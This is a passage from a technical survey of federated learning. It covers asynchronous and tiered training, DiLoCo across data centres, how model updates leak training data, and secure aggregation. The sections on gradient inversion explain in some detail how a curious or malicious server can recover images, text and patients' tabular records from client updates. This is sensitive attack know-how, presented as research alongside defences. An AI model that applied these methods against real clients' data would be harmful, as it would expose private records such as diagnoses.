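The buffer size $K$ determines how stale the updates are. With 1,000 phones training at once, roughly 1,000 other updates arrive while an average phone is training. During that time the model changes about 100 times if $K = 10$, and about 10 times if $K = 100$. A larger buffer therefore gives fresher updates but changes the model less often. When classifying tweets by sentiment, Nguyen and colleagues needed 190,000 client updates to reach their target accuracy with $K = 1$, 125,000 with $K = 10$ and 178,000 with $K = 100$.

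They also compared FedBuff, with $K = 10$, to other methods in simulations with 1,000 clients training at once. The table gives the number of client updates, in thousands, that each method needed.

| Task and target accuracy | FedBuff | FedAsync | FedAvg with server momentum | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photos, 90% | 32 | 37 | 104 | 231 |
| Sentiment of tweets, 69% | 125 | 309 | 216 | over 600 |
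| Small images (CIFAR-10), 60% | 68 | 73 | 123 | 387 |

Most of FedBuff's lead over the synchronous methods comes from training many clients at once, because it changes the model after every 10 updates, while the synchronous methods change it after every 1,000. With only 10 clients training at a time, FedBuff performed about as well as FedAvg with server momentum.

In Meta's tests on real phones, asynchronous training was up to five times as fast as synchronous training with over-selection and used as little as one-eighth of the communication. A million asynchronous updates took 18 hours, after which perplexity was 38.5 for phones at the 99th percentile of data volume. At a concurrency of 1,300, asynchronous training was 4.3 times as fast. Huba and colleagues attributed about half of that speed-up to changing the model more often and the rest to avoiding over-selection bias.

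Chang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning*. In their analysis, fast clients send more updates than slow ones and pull the model towards their own data, with or without a buffer. The two findings are compatible because they concern different populations. Papaya fills each free place with another phone out of millions, so a fast phone gets no extra turns. Chang and colleagues consider a fixed group in which each client starts again when it finishes. If B is three times as fast as A, it contributes three times as often, and the model again ends up near 0.92. A dozen factories training asynchronously should therefore expect this bias, while a keyboard with a hundred million users can largely avoid it. Some bias against slow phones remains even there, because their updates are staler and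 count for less.

Chang and colleagues' solution, ACE, stores the latest gradient from every client and averages all of them whenever a new one arrives. This gives each client equal influence, though some gradients are old. A variant called ACED gives up some of this balance to limit delays. The server needs 800 megabytes of storage for 20 hospitals and a 40-megabyte model, and would need 4 petabytes for 100 million phones with the same model.

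Asynchronous training also complicates privacy. The usual protocols for hiding individual updates from the server add random masks that cancel out when the server sums the updates from a fixed group of clients. So and Güler (2021) pointed out in *Secure Aggregation for Buffered Asynchronous Federated Learning* that a buffer may mix updates from different versions of the model, whose masks may not cancel. They designed a protocol that avoids this problem, while Meta used protected hardware. Google had chosen synchronous rounds partly because its privacy methods needed a fixed set of devices.

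### Traffic and tiers

A model with 10 million weights, at 4 bytes each, takes 40 megabytes to upload. If 6,500 phones report in a round, the server receives 260 gigabytes. With 30% over-selection, it also sends out 8,450 copies of the model, or 338 gigabytes. Over 3,000 rounds, the uploads total 780 terabytes. Rounding each weight to one byte would cut that to 195 terabytes.

A phone uploading a 40-megabyte update at 1 megabyte a second takes 40 seconds. The update may also be larger than the data the phone trained on. For example, 50,000 messages of 100 bytes each take up 5 megabytes. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that updates to language models can be larger than the raw data and accepted that protecting privacy might require this.

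*Tiered* (or *hierarchical*) averaging reduces long-distance traffic. Devices send their updates to a nearby edge server, which averages them and returns the result. After several local rounds, the edge servers send their models to the cloud, which averages those. Suppose the 6,500 devices sit behind 50 gateways, 130 to each, and the cloud averages once for every five local rounds. The cloud then receives 50 models, or 2 gigabytes, instead of the 1,300 gigabytes it would receive over five ordinary rounds.

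The shorter distance to a nearby machine saves little time. *Navigating the Edge-Cloud Continuum* (Belcastro, Marozzo and colleagues, 2025) gives typical delays of about 1 millisecond to a machine on the same premises and more than 20 milliseconds to a distant data centre. Neither is noticeable next to a 40-second upload. Tiers help when the local network is faster or cheaper than the connection to the cloud, as in a factory with its own wi-fi and a mobile link to the outside.

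The drawback is that the sites' models drift apart. Each gateway's model moves towards the data of its own devices until the cloud averages again, just as a client's model does within a round. Grouping devices by location is the natural choice for a network, but it often makes the drift worse because neighbours tend to have similar data.

Tiered averaging also still depends on the central server. *Towards Federated Learning at the Far Edge* (Suimon, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) compares it with peer-to-peer learning for networks of drones, vehicles and other moving devices. The tiered version needs stable links between the edge servers and the cloud server, which remains a single point of failure. Peer-to-peer learning needs only a neighbour within reach, but information spreads slowly because an update takes at least $n$ rounds to reach a device $n$ links away.

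### Less work for weak devices

Some devices cannot train the full model in a reasonable time. The server can give them a *submodel*, a smaller network cut out of the full one. Two layers of 1,000 units have a million weights between them. A device that receives half of the units in each layer trains only 250,000 of those weights, so its memory, computation and upload shrink to about a quarter. The server then averages each weight over the devices that trained it. If weak devices always get the same half, the other weights are trained only on data from strong devices, and participation bias returns in that part of the model.

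A *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a 1,000-by-1,000 table of weights, the correction is the product of a 1,000-by-$r$ table and an $r$-by-1,000 table. With $r = 8$, the two tables together have 16,000 trainable numbers, 1.6% of the original million. The saving is considerable for large language models. Dirhoussi (2026), in *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs*, reports that an adapter with $r = 1$ takes up only a few megabytes, small enough to pass between machines through ordinary cloud storage. The system is not federated, but a federated one would save the same traffic. The device must still store the full model and run it on every record, so adapters suit a hospital with a good computer and a slow connection better than a phone with little memory.

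### Raspberry Pis and Jetsons

Most of these methods have been shown to work in simulations, where the researcher chooses each device's speed. In *Flotilla*, Banerjee, Modi and colleagues (2025) tested five of the methods on 58 real boards of seven types, with between 1 and 32 gigabytes of memory. The boards were 46 Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap single-board computers, and 12 Nvidia Jetsons, which have graphics processors.

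Banerjee and colleagues compared the accuracy that five methods reached in the same amount of time, across 14 combinations of model, hardware and data. Two of the methods were FedAvg and FedAsync. The other three group the clients before choosing among them. TiFL and FedAT group them by speed, and HACCS by their mix of data. FedAT trains synchronously inside each group and asynchronously between groups. FedAvg or FedAsync came first or close to first in all but a few combinations. FedAT won twice and HACCS once, each time with clients whose data differed.

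Real devices do not keep a steady speed, which undermines methods that assign them to fixed speed groups. On one type of Jetson, the middle half of the training times for the same model ranged from 262 to 311 seconds. TiFL favours the group with the highest loss, so it may choose the same few boards repeatedly until they overheat and fail. FedAT had a similar problem, and one of its runs on the Jetsons never got past 16,000 seconds despite many attempts. FedAsync did badly when some clients held very little data, because their updates skewed the shared model.

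Banerjee and colleagues also measured how well their software, Flotilla, handles many clients, using 1,080 simulated devices on six rented cloud machines, with 100 clients per round. Coordination took 1.7% of the time with Flotilla and 54% with Flower, a widely used alternative. Flower (version 1.6) sent its training requests in batches, and about nine seconds passed between the first and the last. The test provides little evidence about slow devices, since all the clients were equally fast. Flotilla can also resume training after its server crashes.

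### The same idea between data centres

Companies that train large language models face a related problem. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange gradients after every step, so they need very fast connections and one broken chip can stop them all. DiLoCo, a method from 2023, lets several clusters train separate copies of the model for many steps before combining their changes. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) classes it as a variant of FedAvg. Like the server-side optimisers in the previous section, DiLoCo treats the average change as a gradient and carries over momentum from earlier rounds. Unlike in federated learning between hospitals, one owner holds all the data and can distribute it evenly, so the copies of the model drift apart less.

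The original DiLoCo still waited for every cluster. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed the wait in much the same way as FedBuff. A central program combines the changes from whichever clusters have reported, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and sends the result back while all of them keep training. (Brendan McMahan, the first author of the 2016 paper on federated averaging, is among the project's advisers.)

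They tested it on eight clusters with two generations of Google's chips. The slowest cluster ran 18% behind the fastest, even before they added random delays. The table shows the results for a model with 2 billion weights when the central program waited for different numbers of clusters.

| Waits for | Share of time spent on useful training | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
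| All eight clusters | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| One cluster | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| One cluster, then a short grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace period, the program usually combined the work of only one cluster at a time, and quality dropped sharply. Waiting at most one training step was enough to collect work from several clusters.

Douillard and colleagues then simulated failures in a system of 1.2 million chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, one fails somewhere every 26 seconds. Eight decoupled clusters spent 88% of their time on useful training, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue on the remaining chips after each failure. The resulting 5-billion-weight models scored almost the same, with 69.8 against 69.7 on text and 58.6 against 59.4 on vision. Decoupled training also matched ordinary training at 9 billion weights.

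Google DeepMind (2026) has since reported training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. At 4 bytes per weight, sending one full copy takes 77 seconds even at 5 gigabits a second, which is far too long to repeat at every training step.

Other groups are trying the approach with less control over their machines. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact average with partial mixing between clusters, so that a failed connection does less harm. The resulting quality was comparable or nearly identical to DiLoCo's. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (October 2026) describes a small language model trained across three supercomputers with different hardware and job queues. Communication added only 6% to the running time when the sites combined their work every 1,000 steps, and the run continued when sites left.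 But after 20,000 steps its perplexity was worse, at 34.7 against 28.2 for a run at a single site. For now, the researchers see the method as a practical way to combine scattered allocations of computer time into one training run, not as a way to produce a better model.

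## What a model update reveals about the data

Whether training runs in rounds, through a buffer or across tiers, the case for its privacy usually takes the same form:

1. The raw data stay on the device.
2. Only model updates leave it.
3. The updates do not reveal the data.
4. Therefore the data are private.

The privacy argument for federated learning has three premises: raw data stay on the device, only model updates are sent, and those updates do not reveal the data. The first holds in ordinary federated learning, with exceptions such as a factory sensor that passes its readings to a gateway. The second holds for the training traffic, although the finished model also goes out to everyone who uses it. The argument depends on the third, because the first two alone establish only that the data travel in a different form.

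McMahan and colleagues are right that an update never contains more information than the records behind it, but an update could contain everything in the records and still stay within that limit. Updates are often large enough to do so. The 40-megabyte update in the previous section was eight times the size of the messages the phone trained on. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) states the now common view that keeping data on the device does not by itself ensure privacy.

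### Four kinds of leakage

- *Membership inference* establishes whether a particular record was in the training data. If the clients are HIV clinics, a yes reveals a diagnosis.
- *Property inference* uncovers a trait of a client's data as a whole, such as the share of smokers among a hospital's patients.
- *Reconstruction* recovers the records themselves, in part or in full. *Gradient inversion* is reconstruction from an update.
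- *Memorisation* occurs in the finished model, which reproduces pieces of its training data. A keyboard would do this if it completed "my card number is" with a stranger's number. Anyone who can use the model can look for such pieces, without ever seeing an update.

An update can resist one of these attacks but not another. A gradient may hold too little detail to reconstruct a photograph but still reveal that a particular person's photograph was in the batch. Hiding the updates also doesn't prevent leaks through memorisation, because the data can leak from the model itself. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, consider gradient inversion the most powerful attack on updates, and most experiments have studied it.

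### Why a gradient contains its input

A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the products and another adjustable number called the *bias*. Suppose the inputs are a patient's age, 60, and blood pressure, 150. Raising the age weight by 0.001 raises the neuron's sum by 0.06, while raising the bias by 0.001 raises it by 0.001. The loss therefore responds 60 times as strongly to the age weight as to the bias, and this ratio equals the patient's age.

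In general, let $x$ be the list of inputs, $w$ the weights, $b$ the bias, and $c$ the rate at which the loss $L$ changes with the neuron's sum. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = c\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{\partial L / \partial w}{\partial L / \partial b} .$$

If $c$ is 0.02, the client's gradient is 1.2 for the age weight, 3.0 for the blood-pressure weight and 0.02 for the bias. The server does not need to know $c$ beforehand, because it can divide the first two numbers by the third to get the age, 60, and the blood pressure, 150.

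Averaging gradients over a batch makes individual records harder to recover. If the batch also includes a second patient, aged 40 with a blood pressure of 120, for whom $c$ is 0.03, the averaged gradients are 1.2, 3.3 and 0.025. Dividing the first two by the third gives an age of 48 and a blood pressure of 132. These are weighted averages that match neither patient, and many other pairs of patients would produce them.

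However, many networks use *ReLU* neurons, which output zero whenever their sum is negative. A record that leaves a neuron at zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one record in the batch activates a neuron, the division returns that record exactly, regardless of batch size.

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extended this to records that no neuron isolates at first. Once the server has recovered one record, it can subtract that record's share from the other gradients, which may isolate another. In the example, if the server has already recovered the first patient's record from a different neuron, it can subtract that patient's share of the averaged gradients, which is 0.6, 1.5 and 0.01. This leaves 0.6, 1.8 and 0.015, and dividing the first two by the third now gives 40 and 120. Error-correcting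 codes use the same kind of chain to recover lost parts of a message.

An honest-but-curious server used this method to recover 94% to 100% of the images, with their labels, from a single gradient computed on a batch of up to 128 ImageNet photographs. It also recovered a complete batch of 64 records from a table. The best earlier method for such a server was limited to about 65 samples with a first layer of the same width. The newer method requires a first layer of ReLU neurons that each receive the whole input, and a client that sends the gradient of a single step. Networks for tables often begin with such a layer, but image networks seldom do, since most first apply small filters to the picture or cut it into patches.

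### Searching for an image that fits

When division fails, the server can search instead. It knows the model's weights $w$ and the client's gradient $g$, and looks for an input whose gradient would be the same:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; d\bigl(\nabla_w L(w; x, y),\, g\bigr) + \lambda R(x) .$$

$y$ is the label, which the server can often work out separately, and $d$ measures the distance between two gradients. $R$ penalises implausible images, such as those with large jumps between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The server starts from random noise, computes the gradient it would have produced, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to reduce the mismatch.

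Zhu and colleagues introduced this *gradient matching* in 2019 and recovered images from LeNet, a small early network. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues added the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels and recovered larger images from deeper networks. According to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025), the objective has hardly changed since.

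Reconstructing the training data from a gradient is harder when many different inputs fit the gradient about equally well. Each 224 by 224 colour image in the batch adds 150,528 unknowns. Guo and colleagues derived an upper limit on the reconstruction error that, apart from a term that shrinks as the search proceeds, grows with the square root of batch size times the number of pixels per image. Going from one image to 16 quadruples it, and going from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 multiplies it by seven. The derivation assumes a bowl-shaped search problem, which is not the case for real networks, but their experiments show the same trend. They also found that gradient matching is harder when devices run several local training steps per round, as is normal in FedAvg.

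### Modern image networks

Valadi and colleagues tested whether gradient matching still works on networks that people would deploy today. They assumed an honest-but-curious server and made its task easy. In nearly all tests, the client trained on one image for one step, the server knew the label, and the researchers chose vulnerable images.

Many networks use *batch normalisation*, which rescales values by the mean and variance of the current batch. These statistics can strengthen the attack. Clients often send the server a running average made up of 90% of the old average and 10% of the current batch's value. The server sent out the old average, so it can calculate the batch's value. If the average moves from 2.0 to 2.1, the client's batch had a mean of 10 × 2.1 − 9 × 2.0 = 3.0. The search can then favour images with that mean.

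| Network and data | Result |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with normalisation before each filter, 16 small images | Recognisable images |
| ResNet-18 with normalisation after each filter, 16 small images | Nothing meaningful |
| Swin-T, one ImageNet photograph | Coarse shapes and colours |
| Swin-T, two ImageNet photographs | Almost pure noise |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16, one ImageNet photograph | Noise, or faint overall colour |
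| YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR (object detectors), one photograph | Noise, or faint overall colour |

A model's architecture affects how much its updates leak, in ways that are hard to predict. The two versions of ResNet-18 have the same depth, width and capacity, and differ only in the order of operations. The second version became vulnerable when clients normalised with fixed averages instead of averages from their own batch, and YOLOv8-nano became slightly vulnerable under the same condition. Swin-T and SwinV2-T leaked accurate images when the researchers adapted their first layers to 32-by-32 pictures, as experimenters often do.

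A failed attack may only mean that the search was poor, so Valadi and colleagues built a test that uses the true image, which a real attacker would not have. The test moves in small steps from random noise to the true image and compares each step with ten random steps of the same length. If a random step often reduces the gradient mismatch more than the step toward the true image, the mismatch cannot guide the search. This happened at 88% to 97% of the points for the three detectors in normal training. They also started the search from a partly noisy copy of the true image. On three of the five networks they had adapted to small pictures, the result was only as good as the starting copy, so the gradient had contributed little.

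Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstruction by gradient matching is unlikely for modern, performance-optimised networks that classify images or detect objects, even with one image per batch. They acknowledge that they tested each setting on one target image, chose the ImageNet image for its vulnerability on Swin-T, and judged success partly by eye. Their test also could not distinguish vulnerable from resistant networks at 224 by 224 pixels. They note that they excluded attackers who hold an image generator trained on similar pictures, and that they assumed the server does not tamper with the model.

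Their last limit matters most to hospitals, because common medical-imaging set-ups use small networks and low resolution, much like the ones that leaked. The conclusion does not cover the division attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, which works on a different kind of network. It also does not settle cases that involve tabular data, such as the Swedish pilot that two healthcare providers did not extend after the privacy authority raised the risk of gradient inversion.

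### Why text leaks more easily

A language model first turns each *token*, a word or piece of a word, into a fixed list of numbers called its *embedding*. Companies often fine-tune the model by freezing it and training only small added layers called *adapters*. These differ from the low-rank adapters (LoRA) of the previous section, which adjust existing tables of weights. Adapters seem safer to share because the client sends so few numbers.

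*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a server can use an adapter's gradient to identify the tokens in a training batch. When the adapter is placed directly after the embeddings, its gradient consists of weighted sums of the embeddings in the batch. An honest-but-curious server knows the whole frozen embedding table, so it can check whether each vocabulary token's embedding lies in the space spanned by those sums. In three dimensions, the embeddings of two tokens span a plane, and a third token's embedding lies in that plane only by coincidence. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so false matches are rare as long as the batch contains far fewer distinct tokens than the embeddings have dimensions.

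The checks give the server an unordered bag of words. The server then builds sentences from the bag, discards the ungrammatical ones, and tests the rest against the gradient of a later adapter.

The server can try every token in GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, but not every possible 16-by-16-pixel image patch, because a patch contains 768 colour values with 256 possible levels each. Freezing the model removes most of the gradient, which weakens gradient matching, but it also keeps the early layers fixed and known, so the server can compute exactly what each candidate token would contribute.

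Researchers score recovered text with ROUGE. ROUGE-1 is the percentage of the original's words that appear in the reconstruction, and ROUGE-2 is the same percentage for pairs of adjacent words. If the original is "the dog bit the man" and the server recovers "the man bit the dog", ROUGE-1 is 100 and ROUGE-2 is 75.

Chen and colleagues attacked three models, BERT, GPT2-Large and Qwen2.5-7B, on one collection of sentences about grammar and two of film reviews. With batches of up to eight sentences, both scores were at least 99 for every model and collection. With 128 sentences, the scores were still 100 for Qwen on all three collections and for GPT2-Large on the grammar sentences. For GPT2-Large on both sets of film reviews, the scores fell to 0 with batches of 64 or more.

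They attribute the drop to GPT-2's one-way attention, in which a word's representation depends only on the words before it, but Qwen's attention is one-way too. Another of their results explains the difference better. The attack can identify at most as many distinct tokens as the adapter's narrow layer has neurons. That layer was half as wide as the model, so it had 640 neurons for GPT2-Large and 1,792 for Qwen. A batch of 64 film reviews could well contain more than 640 distinct tokens but fewer than 1,792.

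Sending only the largest gradient values offers little protection. When clients dropped 90% of all values, the attack still recovered about 60% to 65% of the text, and when they dropped 99%, it recovered about a quarter. Recovery fell below 5% only when they dropped 99.9%, and by then the model could no longer learn properly.

*FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that scores lower but works on more kinds of model and does not need to know how the client fine-tunes. It combines gradient matching with a similar check on embeddings. The table gives ROUGE-1 for batches of four grammar sentences.

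| Model | All weights trained | Low-rank adapters | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.6 | 72.5 | 49.6 |
| GPT-2 | 94.3 | 61.9 | 45.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion weights) | 96.6 | 55.7 | 41.1 |

Training fewer weights reduced leakage in this case. The adapter scores are probably so far below those of Chen and colleagues because the adapters were deeper in the model, where the gradient no longer mixes plain embeddings.

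Larger batches also reduced leakage. With all weights trained, GPT-2's ROUGE-1 on the grammar sentences fell from 93 at 16 sentences per batch to 33 at 128, and on hospital notes it fell from 77 to 20. Larger models leaked more. At 64 sentences per batch, ROUGE-1 was 52 for Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights and 69 with 70 billion.

Even an imperfect reconstruction can seriously compromise privacy. Meerza and colleagues recovered a line about a newborn in intensive care almost word for word from a batch of four hospital notes. The reconstruction dropped the last letter of the baby's name and garbled the word "sepsis". The experiments on hospital notes with batches of four took 39 hours with BERT and 14 with Llama-2.

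### When the server alters the model

An honest-but-curious server can only analyze the gradients that the agreed model produces, but a malicious server can choose weights that make the gradients reveal more about the training data.

A server can set the first layer so that each neuron responds only to records whose weighted sum of features exceeds some threshold. Two neurons with slightly different thresholds then respond to the same records, except for those that fall between the thresholds. Subtracting one neuron's gradient from the other's, after rescaling, leaves only the contribution of those records. If there is just one, dividing the difference in weight gradients by the difference in bias gradients recovers it.

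Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, applied this principle to a client with 2,048 records from an American income survey. The server narrowed the gaps from round to round and recovered every record exactly in 11 rounds. It could also prove which gaps held a single record. An earlier method took 20 rounds under the most favourable assumptions. After four rounds it had returned nearly 1,000 correct records along with about 430 false ones, and the attacker had no way to tell them apart. False records are often harder to spot in this kind of data than in photographs, because a mixture of several people's ages and incomes looks like another person's record.

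The attack needs the same client in round after round, and hospitals usually take part that often but phones seldom do. Phones are more exposed to attacks that need only one round. With the malicious version of their attack, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 98% of a batch of 300 from one gradient without any outside data. Language models are vulnerable too. Diana and colleagues cite studies in which targeted changes to transformers, the networks behind most language models, let the server recover the input directly.

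Diana and colleagues assume that clients apply whatever model they receive, but clients can protect themselves better by inspecting it. In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) had clients check for statistically improbable weights and unusual loss and gradient behaviour. These checks caught even recent attacks that their inventors had presented as far stealthier, without changing the training protocol. Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that no such attack can be both highly effective and well hidden in realistic federations, with normalisation layers and several local steps. Diana and colleagues expect their attack to be harder to detect because the server can choose realistic-looking weights and vary them between rounds.

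Detecting a malicious server also depends on who does the checking. *TIGER*, a 2026 paper on recovering text, notes that clients may be able to detect such a server when they can audit the model or the protocol. Each hospital in a federation can run its own audit. On phones, the company that runs the server usually writes the client software too, so a check built into that software protects users from an intruder on the server but does little to protect them from the company itself.

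Some changes to the model would pass any such check. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, fine-tuned an image network with low-rank adapters. The frozen network gives the server little information about where each image patch belongs, so reconstructions are often jumbled. So the researchers had the server openly specify, before training began, extra trainable position values in every layer. They report that this does not harm accuracy, and they class the server as honest but curious.

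When the attack used an image generator trained on similar pictures, adding the extra values cut the squared error of the reconstructions to roughly a tenth of its previous level on small images, a sixth on faces and a fifteenth on cars. The pictures were at most 128 pixels wide. Guo and colleagues attacked image networks fine-tuned in such resource-saving ways, and succeeded at low resolution but failed on ImageNet photographs.

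The third premise is therefore not true in general, and the risk depends on the data, the model and the server. The table applies when the server can read each client's update separately and without added noise. Secure aggregation prevents the server from reading individual updates, and differential privacy requires adding noise.

| Data | Honest-but-curious server | Malicious server |
|---|---|---|
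| Images | Reconstruction is improbable with modern networks, but feasible with some small or older ones, with a fully connected first layer, or with a generator trained on similar pictures | Feasible for batches of several hundred when the first layer is fully connected, though clients that check the model can catch many attacks |
| Text | Likely for small batches, even when most of the model is frozen; less complete as batches grow, and when adapters are narrow or sit deep in the model | At least as likely, since the server can alter the model to pass on its input |
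| Tables | Feasible when the first layer is fully connected and the client sends the gradient of a single step | Complete recovery is possible if the client joins about a dozen rounds and does not check the model |

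## Secure aggregation: adding up updates the server cannot read

Gradient inversion works best on a single client's update, but federated averaging doesn't need individual updates. The server needs only the sum of the clients' changes, each multiplied by that client's number of records, and the total number of records. In the first example of federated averaging, two clients with 100 and 300 records changed a weight by −2 and +2. They could report −200 and +600, along with their record counts. The weighted changes add up to 400 and so do the record counts, so the average change is +1, as before. *Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server these totals while hiding each client's numbers.

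### What the server learns

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, stated the guarantee exactly. Let $x_u$ be the update of client $u$, and let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of clients whose updates reach the server in time. The server learns

$$\sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} x_u$$

and nothing about the individual updates beyond what this sum implies. The proof describes a program that knows only the sum and generates imitation protocol messages. No efficient test can tell the imitations from the messages the server really receives, so the real messages hold no further usable information. The server does find out which clients took part. If some clients pass it their own updates, it can subtract them and learn the sum of the rest.

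The sum can still reveal private information. Some weights in a keyboard model change only when a person types a particular word, so a change in the total shows that someone in the cohort typed it, though not who. Secure aggregation also doesn't ensure that the total is correct. A client that doubles its values distorts the total, and a server that cannot read individual updates cannot easily screen out the bad ones. A later section examines this conflict between privacy and screening.

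Encryption in transit, the kind that protects connections to websites, provides much less privacy than secure aggregation. It stops outsiders from reading an update on its way, but the server decrypts each one on arrival. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It doesn't guarantee privacy by itself, because whoever holds the decryption key can decrypt a single update as easily as the total. Some secure aggregation protocols use it and keep the key away from the server. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change a result, usually by adding noise. Secure aggregation produces the exact total and doesn't limit what that total reveals.

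### Masks that cancel

The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues hides each update by adding or subtracting random numbers that cancel when the server sums the updates. It uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, so clients first round their updates. Suppose the limit is 100 and clients 1, 2 and 3 hold the values 12, 30 and 7. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask: 55 for clients 1 and 2, 21 for clients 1 and 3, and 80 for clients 2 and 3. The lower-numbered client in each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

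| Client | Value | Masks | Sends (modulo 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +55 +21 | 88 |
| 2 | 30 | −55 +80 | 55 |
| 3 | 7 | −21 −80 | 6 |

The server adds 88, 55 and 6 to get 149, which wraps around to 49, the sum of 12, 30 and 7. The masks cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The three messages are equally consistent with any three values that add up to 49, so they reveal only the sum.

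Phones usually cannot contact one another directly, so the server has to carry the messages that set up the masks without learning the masks. *Key agreement* makes this possible. In the Diffie–Hellman method, everyone knows two numbers, say 5 and 23. Client 1 picks a private key, 3, and publishes the remainder of 5³ divided by 23, which is 10. Client 2 picks 4 and publishes the remainder of 5⁴, which is 4. Client 1 then computes 4³ and client 2 computes 10⁴, and both get the remainder 18. The server relays 10 and 4 but never receives 18. It could find the private keys by trial and error with numbers this small, but not with the 256-bit keys used in real systems.

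Each pair feeds its shared number into a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret into a long string of random-looking numbers. A pair can therefore create a mask for a 40-megabyte update by exchanging two 32-byte keys.

### When a client drops out

If client 3 loses its connection after agreeing on masks, the server receives only 88 and 55, which add up to 143, or 43 modulo 100. This total still includes the masks 21 and 80, which client 3's masked update would have cancelled. The two masks add up to 101, or 1 modulo 100, and subtracting 1 from 43 gives 42, the sum of 12 and 30. The server therefore needs a way to find those two masks without client 3.

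In *secret sharing*, each client splits its private key into shares, one for each client, before sending any masked value. Any $t$ shares rebuild the key, and fewer than $t$ reveal nothing about it. For $t = 2$, Adi Shamir's method uses a straight line. If client 3's key is 40, it picks a random slope, such as 17, and adds it to the key once, twice and three times to get the shares 57, 74 and 91 (numbers wrap around at 101). Clients 1 and 2, who hold 57 and 74, can subtract one share from the other to find the slope, then subtract the slope from 57 to recover 40. Someone who knows only 57 cannot narrow down the key, because a line through that share could lead to any key. Higher thresholds use curves instead of lines.

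Clients encrypt these shares for one another, so the server can relay them without reading them. When client 3 drops out, the server collects the other two clients' shares of client 3's key, rebuilds the key and regenerates both masks.

This creates a new danger, because client 3 may only have been slow. If its 6 arrives after the server has recovered the masks, the server can compute 6 + 21 + 80 = 107 and read off the 7. Each client therefore adds a second, personal mask, which it also splits into shares. If client 3's personal mask is 62, it sends 68, and removing the pairwise masks leaves 69, which reveals nothing. For each client, the survivors hand over shares of its private key if it dropped out, or shares of its personal mask if it did not, but never both.

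A malicious server could try to collect both kinds of share for client 3 by telling half the cohort that the client dropped out and the other half that it survived. The server needs $t$ shares of each kind, so if $t$ is more than half of the cohort, at least one client would have to supply both, which an honest client refuses to do. In the version that withstands a malicious server, the clients also sign the list of survivors so they can detect contradictory lists.

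If clients may collude with the server, the threshold must be higher. With 1,000 clients and a threshold of 667, the protocol tolerates up to 333 colluding clients and up to 333 dropouts, and the sum still includes updates from at least 334 honest clients. If fewer than 667 clients remain, the server cannot remove the masks and the round fails.

### The cost of a large cohort

Every client exchanges shares with every other, so the server relays about a million encrypted shares for a cohort of 1,000 and about 100 million for a cohort of 10,000. Each client's extra traffic is modest when the model is large. With 1,024 clients and updates of about a million 16-bit values, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the increase comes from sending each value in 26 bits, the size needed to hold a sum of 1,024 such values.

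Computation grows faster. Bonawitz and colleagues timed their protocol on one processor core, for updates of 100,000 numbers and an honest-but-curious server. The table gives the computing time in seconds, excluding network delays.

| Clients | Each client | Server, no dropouts | Server, 10% drop out | Server, 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 62 | 143 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 181 | 414 |

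Dropouts add a lot of computation because the server must regenerate the mask between each missing client and each survivor. If 100 of 1,000 clients drop out, the server must regenerate 90,000 of these masks, each as long as the model, compared with only 1,000 personal masks if nobody drops out. The time also grows in proportion to the model's size, so unmasking 10 million weights with 10% dropouts would take about five hours on one core, although the server can divide the work among many.

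*Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* reduces each client's overhead by having it share masks with a limited set of neighbours instead of with everyone. The overhead per client then grows far more slowly than the cohort.

### One message per client

Giving each client fewer neighbours does not remove the waiting. A masking protocol needs all its clients online together, first to exchange keys and later to help with unmasking. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of phones that check in at ten per second. Gathering 10,000 of them takes over 15 minutes, and by then the first may have gone offline. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reports that Google has run two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but that the need to keep phones online through several rounds limited its use.

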